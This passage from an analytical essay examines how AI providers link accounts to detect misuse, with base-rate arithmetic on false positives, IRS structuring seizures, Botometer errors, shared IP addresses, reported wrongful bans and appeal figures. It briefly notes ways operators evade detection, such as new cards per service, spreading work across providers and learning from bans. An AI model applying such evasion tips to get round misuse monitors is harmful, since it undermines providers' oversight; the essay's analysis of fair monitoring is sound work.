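In one version, each company hashes its identifiers into numbers and raises them to a secret power. Suppose both have a card whose hash is 5, company A's secret power is 3 and company B's is 4. Both companies keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

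- A calculates 5³, which leaves 10, and sends it to B. B calculates 10⁴, which leaves 18.
- B calculates 5⁴, which leaves 4, and sends it to A. A calculates 4³, which also leaves 18.

The results match because the order of the two powers makes no difference. A card with the hash 7 would end up as 16. Real systems use far larger numbers, so that neither company can work backwards from what it receives.

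The method finds only exact matches, so it can compare cards or phone numbers but not two differently worded requests for the same kit. An operator who buys a new card for each service escapes it. Since Stripe's card fingerprints differ between businesses, the companies would have to start from the card numbers or ask Stripe to do the matching.

A match by itself also tells one company that a person is a customer of the other. A dishonest participant could add guessed phone numbers to its list to see which match. Companies can reduce both risks by limiting the number of queries and having one side enter only accounts it has banned for serious misuse.

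### Sharing between banks and between AI companies

Since 2001, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act has given US banks a legal way to share customer information. If Ana's two banks each hold part of her cash and one suspects that it comes from crime, they may exchange what they know about her, including her name. Participation is voluntary.

The law requires both banks to have registered with FinCEN and to keep the information secure. They may use it only for purposes such as reporting money laundering or deciding whether to keep an account. A bank that follows the rules is protected from lawsuits over sharing the information or not telling the customer, so Ana may never find out why her second bank closed her account.

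AI companies already share some information. Anthropic gives technical indicators of distillation campaigns to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. OpenAI's privacy policy for European users lists security and safety partners among its sources of information.

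Companies also report users to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for the figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals are rising. In Europe, a company needs a firm legal basis to report users. The court in the Meta case held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to help the police, because that purpose is unrelated to its business.

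The NSA, CISA and FBI want much more sharing among industry, the US government and allied nations. They argue that Chinese AI companies deliberately spread their work over several providers so that no single provider can see it all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed a similar plan when Congress debated the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. They objected that it gave companies broad immunity and did too little to keep personal information from reaching agencies such as the NSA.

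The agencies are right that no company can see the whole of such a campaign in its own logs. But their case is strongest for sharing signs of confirmed misuse, such as an unpublished prompt template or the addresses of a known account farm. Correlating ordinary traffic across providers would draw in data on nearly everyone who uses AI, and chats contain more intimate material than most bank records.

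Shared data described as "technical" can still identify people. Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. A scheme for AI companies could adopt the register and limited purposes of section 314(b), exclude chat text unless a company has confirmed serious misuse, and require companies to tell people afterwards if shared information led to them losing an account, unless this would endanger an investigation.

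## What happens when innocent accounts are linked to misuse?

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what the provider restricts. If a monitor wrongly stops one session, a customer loses an answer and can ask again. If the provider wrongly closes an account, one person loses the service. If it closes all the accounts in an organisation or cluster, everyone in it loses access at once, including people whose own activity raised no suspicion.

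### Most flagged clusters can be innocent

Suppose a service has 100,000 clusters of linked accounts, 100 of which are malicious. A detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, both counted by cluster. It flags 90 malicious clusters and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged clusters are malicious. If each cluster has 20 accounts and the provider bans every flagged cluster, it removes 19,980 harmless accounts while stopping 90 operators.

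At the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01 percent for nine in ten flagged clusters to be malicious. For comparison, the online monitor that Brown and colleagues built wrongly refused a request in about 1.5 to 4.3 percent of harmless conversations.

Grouping accounts does not by itself increase the share of innocent accounts that are banned. If all harmless clusters are the same size, banning 1 percent of them removes 1 percent of harmless accounts. But large clusters are often easier to flag by mistake, because more accounts produce more coincidences. Suppose that nine in ten harmless clusters have 10 accounts and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, while the rest have 110 accounts and a rate of 5.5 percent. The average cluster then has 20 accounts, and 1 percent of clusters are wrongly flagged. With 100,000 such clusters, banning the flagged ones would remove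 about 65,000 of the 2 million harmless accounts, or 3.25 percent.

A correctly flagged cluster can also contain accounts of unrelated customers, since a chain of weak links may join them to an operator's accounts. If two of the 20 accounts in each malicious cluster belonged to unrelated customers, the provider would ban another 180 innocent accounts.

### Lawful money seized for structuring

For years, the IRS has punished people for structuring, a pattern of split transactions. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), audits the agency's seizures. The auditors randomly sampled 306 of 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. In all of them, the government had used a civil process, which needs no criminal conviction, and structuring was the main reason for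 the seizure.

The auditors could establish where the money came from in 278 cases. In 252 of these (91 percent), they found no evidence of an illegal source or of any illegal activity apart from the alleged structuring. The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231 cases, the government kept $17.1 million.

Investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of transactions and usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. In 54 investigations the owners gave realistic explanations, but in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that anyone had considered the explanations. Such explanations can be ordinary. One grocer regularly deposited less than $10,000 because the store's insurance covered cash losses only up to that amount. The IRS had examined the store nine months earlier and found no violations, but the government still tried to take the money before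 dropping its case.

Splitting lawful money to avoid a report is still an offence, so some of these owners had broken the law, and the 91 percent is not a false positive rate. But the seizures were meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and most of them did not. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it banned everyone who appeared to spread requests over several accounts without checking what the requests were for.

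One likely cause does not apply to AI companies. Agencies that helped with a seizure could receive up to 80 percent of the proceeds, while an AI company loses revenue when it bans a paying customer.

The IRS largely stopped seizing money from legal sources for structuring in October 2014, and Congress put limits into law in 2019. Under 31 U.S.C. § 5317, the IRS may seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime. If the owner asks for a court hearing, the government must show probable cause for both the structuring and the underlying crime.

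The IRS also sent about 1,861 letters to people who had lost money since October 2009. It received 464 petitions, according to its testimony. It granted 174 of the 208 that it could decide itself and returned $9.9 million. It recommended that the Justice Department grant 194 of the other 256. The IRS therefore sided with most petitioners when it reviewed their cases again, but many of the people it wrote to apparently never petitioned.

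### Politicians mistaken for bots

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, a popular tool that scored how likely a Twitter account was to be automated. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots openly described themselves as bots, so the test should have been easy.

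The researchers then resampled the accounts so that 15 percent were bots, one estimate of the share on Twitter as a whole. At a threshold used in an earlier study, 41 percent of the accounts Botometer flagged belonged to humans, and the tool missed about 80 percent of the bots. When the humans were all German politicians, they made up 76 percent of the flagged accounts.

These results imply false positive rates of only about 2.5 percent and 5.6 percent. If one account in 1,000 were a bot, the same proportion as malicious clusters in the example above, a tool with the lower rate and the same recall would be wrong about more than 99 percent of the accounts it flagged.

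Botometer also worked less well for some groups than others. Its AUC was 0.93 for telling US politicians from bots but 0.77 for German politicians. Most of the politicians it wrongly flagged were largely inactive on Twitter during the test, so it had little data on them. An AI provider would probably have similar trouble with new customers and with languages that are rare in its training data.

Scores also changed over time. During the three months, 7.4 percent of the German politicians had scores on both sides of the threshold, compared with 0.6 percent of the US politicians. A provider that checks every account daily and acts on the first bad score will therefore catch more innocent people than if it checked each account once. It could wait for several bad scores, but that would also give the operator more time. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 of the tool and note that version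 4 performed better overall.

### Thousands of people behind one address

The older internet address system, IPv4, allows only 4.3 billion addresses. Many internet providers therefore put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address, using a technique called carrier-grade network address translation. These customers usually don't know they are sharing an address, whereas VPN users choose to share one.

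Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, studied shared IP addresses at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. The median share of requests that were automated was about the same for shared and unshared addresses (4.8 and 4.7 percent), and the mean was lower for shared ones (7 percent against 13.1 percent). Yet websites limited the rate of requests from shared addresses three times as often, probably because many people together send more requests. Slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025) report 16 times as many requests per shared address as per unshared address.

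The people most affected live in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia, where the highest proportion of addresses is shared. North American and European organisations received the biggest blocks of addresses decades ago, which left fewer for regions that came online later. African internet companies also seem to put more customers behind each shared address.

Suppose one customer in 10,000 misuses an AI service, and the provider blocks every address that misuse comes from. A customer who shares an address with 999 others has a 9.5 percent chance of losing access because of one of them, while a customer with a private address has no such risk.

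Providers can reduce this harm by recognising shared addresses and giving them little weight when linking accounts. Cloudflare's classifier sorted addresses into carrier-shared, VPN or proxy, and unshared with 98 percent accuracy. Most of its errors were VPN or proxy addresses misclassified as carrier-shared, so leniency towards carriers' customers would sometimes benefit operators who use proxies.

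### Wrongful bans at AI services

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company called Belo, whose 60 employees used Claude in their daily work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's email cited its usage policy without identifying a violation, and that the only way to appeal was an online form. Belo got its access back after 15 hours and was told the ban had been a false positive. One of its executives had complained publicly, so it is hard to know how long a less visible company would have waited.

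An anonymous employee of an agricultural technology firm described a similar ban on about 70 people. According to alpinisme, in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, each employee received an individual email with a link to a personal appeal, and they learned that Anthropic had banned the whole organisation only by talking to each other. The firm's API keys kept working, although its administrators could no longer see the usage or the bills. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the firm had broken a rule. If this account is accurate, the ban shut out every employee even if the firm was innocent, and it would not have stopped a guilty firm from continuing through the API.

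An issue caused OpenAI to suspend some users incorrectly on June 5, 2026, according to Pulsetic's *Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notice. The incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes. The notice doesn't include the number of users affected or the cause of the issue.

In October 2026, Claude users reported that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they verified their identity with Russian passports, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic's published policy restricts locations and does not mention citizenship. These complaints are hard to judge because Anthropic had not commented and some of the banned users may have been using Claude from Russia through a VPN. But a passport shows citizenship, not location, so a provider that treated it as proof of location would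 wrongly ban people who had emigrated.

A ban can also cut off services other than the AI service. In November 2026, a developer lost their whole Google account while completing an ID check for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google attributed this to an error in its protections against account hijacking, unrelated to AI use, and restored the account within a day. Google added that it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity and then disables only that service. This limit is sensible because someone wrongly accused of misusing a chatbot should not also lose their email and photos.

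### What appeal figures show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic published the same figures for the previous half-year.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
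| Share of bans overturned | 0.12% | 0.37% |

About 96 percent of banned accounts did not appeal, so the last row is not an error rate. If bans on those accounts were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That is probably far too high, because operators who create accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal when they can open another. The true figure could be almost anywhere between the last row's figure and this estimate.

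The success rate of appeals tripled while bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have handled appeals more generously. It does not separate the figures by reason, or show how many accounts it banned for their own activity and how many for a link to another account, so outsiders cannot compare the error rates of different units of aggregation.

### More proof for larger units

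A simple calculation shows why a larger unit needs stronger evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged unit is malicious and *n* the number of people in it. Let *H* be the harm that a ban on a malicious unit prevents, measured in wrongful bans of one person. If everyone in the unit is innocent when the flag is wrong, banning does more good than harm only when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*n*, or

*p* > *n* / (*n* + *H*).

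Suppose *H* is 10, meaning that stopping an operator is worth ten wrongful bans.

| People in the unit | Probability needed for a ban |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 60 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Each flagged cluster in the base-rate example has 20 accounts and an 8 percent chance of being malicious, far below the 67 percent needed to justify restricting it. But for extremely dangerous misuse, such as work on a more transmissible virus, *H* might be 1,000, and a 2 percent chance would then be enough to justify restricting all the flagged clusters while staff investigate.

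The formula is a poor guide for single accounts. At a threshold of 9 percent, a provider could ban ten innocent people for each operator, which few people would consider fair even if it reduced total harm.

### Requiring two kinds of link

A provider can lower its risk of acting against a whole cluster of harmless accounts by first requiring a second kind of evidence. For example, a second test might confirm 80 percent of the malicious clusters that the first one flagged, but only 5 percent of the harmless ones.

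| Rule | Malicious clusters | Harmless clusters | Share malicious | Harmless accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 90 | 999 | 8% | 19,980 |
| Both tests, with independent errors | 72 | 50 | 59% | 1,000 |
| Both tests, with shared causes of error | 72 | 335 | 18% | 6,700 |

The last row assumes that 300 of the 999 harmless clusters are households or small offices that pass both tests for the same reason. A family that shares a card probably also shares a home network and a tablet, and all three links exist because the family lives together. A shared card and matching pieces of the same phishing kit make a much better pair of tests, because people who share a card for household reasons rarely also split up a phishing kit between their accounts.

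The drawback of the second test is that it clears 18 malicious clusters that the first one caught. The provider could still watch these or restrict individual accounts within them. Even if the errors are independent, 59 percent is below the 67 percent needed to ban a cluster of 20, so the provider would have to look more closely at the remaining 122 clusters.

### Slowing and checking before banning

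A provider can often learn more by first restricting a cluster lightly. It could slow the accounts down, refuse only the riskiest requests, or ask each user to verify a phone number. Google is expanding text-message verification so that more people can recover suspended accounts themselves.

Milder measures need less proof. If a phone check harms an innocent person a hundredth as much as a ban, checking all 20 people in a cluster does as much harm as 0.2 wrongful bans. With *H* at 10, a check that worked as well as a ban would be worthwhile above a probability of 2 percent. If it stopped only half of the operators, the threshold would be about 4 percent, still below the 8 percent in the example.

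Many operators would pass a phone check. At the 26 cents that Maleki and colleagues give for verifying a US number, verifying all 1,800 accounts in the 90 malicious clusters would cost $468. A phone check works well for clearing people wrongly suspected of being fake, but it does little to stop a well-funded operator. It also shuts out some honest people who cannot use their phone number or do not want to share it.

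When misuse is serious, refusing the dangerous requests is a better first step because the operator cannot get around it by paying for a text message. The 60 employees at Belo could have continued nearly all of their work under such a restriction. A provider that suspects one employee could also suspend that person first and contact the organisation's administrator, unless the administrator may be part of the misuse.

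### Human review

One person could review all 1,089 flagged clusters in the example in about 14 weeks, at 30 minutes each. But spending ten minutes on each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in six months would take about 1,800 people working full time over the same period. It therefore makes sense to save careful review for appeals and for decisions that affect many people.

Human review does not guarantee a fair decision. In the structuring audit, people investigated every case but still often ignored a realistic explanation. Anthropic told one of the users in Meduza's article that its team had reviewed the automated findings, but did not tell the user what the findings were. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that AI also often handles appeals against mistaken bans on Facebook and Instagram. If the appeal system relies on the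 same signals as the system that issued the ban, it will tend to repeat the mistake.

A reviewer should see the evidence against the link as well as the evidence for it. The evidence against it would include how many other customers use a shared address, or whether accounts that share a card have different names, working hours and projects.

### Reasons and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that store content for users to give reasons when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. They must describe the facts they relied on and disclose any use of automation. Online platforms above a certain size must also handle complaints, and they can't leave those decisions to automation alone.

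The act was written for services that host content, and it does not clearly cover AI chats. Anthropic considers only certain features of Claude.ai to be covered, so a customer banned over an ordinary private chat may have no such rights.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A decision may still count as solely automated if a human reviewer approves whatever the system recommends. The article allows exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Losing a tool that somebody needs to earn a living is a stronger case for a significant effect than losing a chatbot used for recipes, which may not qualify. The right belongs to individuals, so a company like Belo could not rely on it, though an employee might.

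Providers could also correct many more mistaken bans by rechecking the whole cluster when one member shows that the link was wrong, rather than restoring only that member's account. In the first half of 2026, about 3.5 percent of banned accounts appealed to Anthropic. If the members of a wrongly banned cluster of 20 appealed independently at that rate, there would be a 51 percent chance of at least one appeal.

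People also need a way to save their work while they wait. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, banned users of its individual plans can still log in to export their data.

### Do explanations help operators?

Providers have a good reason to reveal little, because an operator who learns which link exposed the accounts can avoid it next time. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser note that bot makers adjust to new detection methods and are often ahead of researchers. When Brown and colleagues let testers see their monitor's scores and clusters, the testers found weaknesses in it. Waiting for a reply to a warning also helps operators, because a campaign that needs only a few more requests can finish in the meantime.

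Withholding explanations for bans protects a detector less than it may seem, because operators also learn from the bans themselves. Someone with many accounts can compare the banned ones with the rest, while an innocent person with one account has nothing to compare. In the base-rate example, 999 of the 1,089 explanations would go to harmless clusters.

A provider could also give a useful explanation without revealing the linking signal. It could tell customers which rule it thinks they broke, roughly when, and whether it acted because of their own requests or because of a link to another account. An innocent customer could respond to that, for instance by explaining that several employees share a card. An operator would learn that the provider had connected some accounts, but the simultaneous bans would already have revealed that.

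If a detailed reason would expose an investigation into a weapons project, the provider could justifiably withhold the evidence from the customer and give it to an independent reviewer instead. During any delay, the provider can refuse dangerous requests immediately but postpone the decision on a ban, so that a malicious operator gains little from the wait and an innocent customer can keep working.
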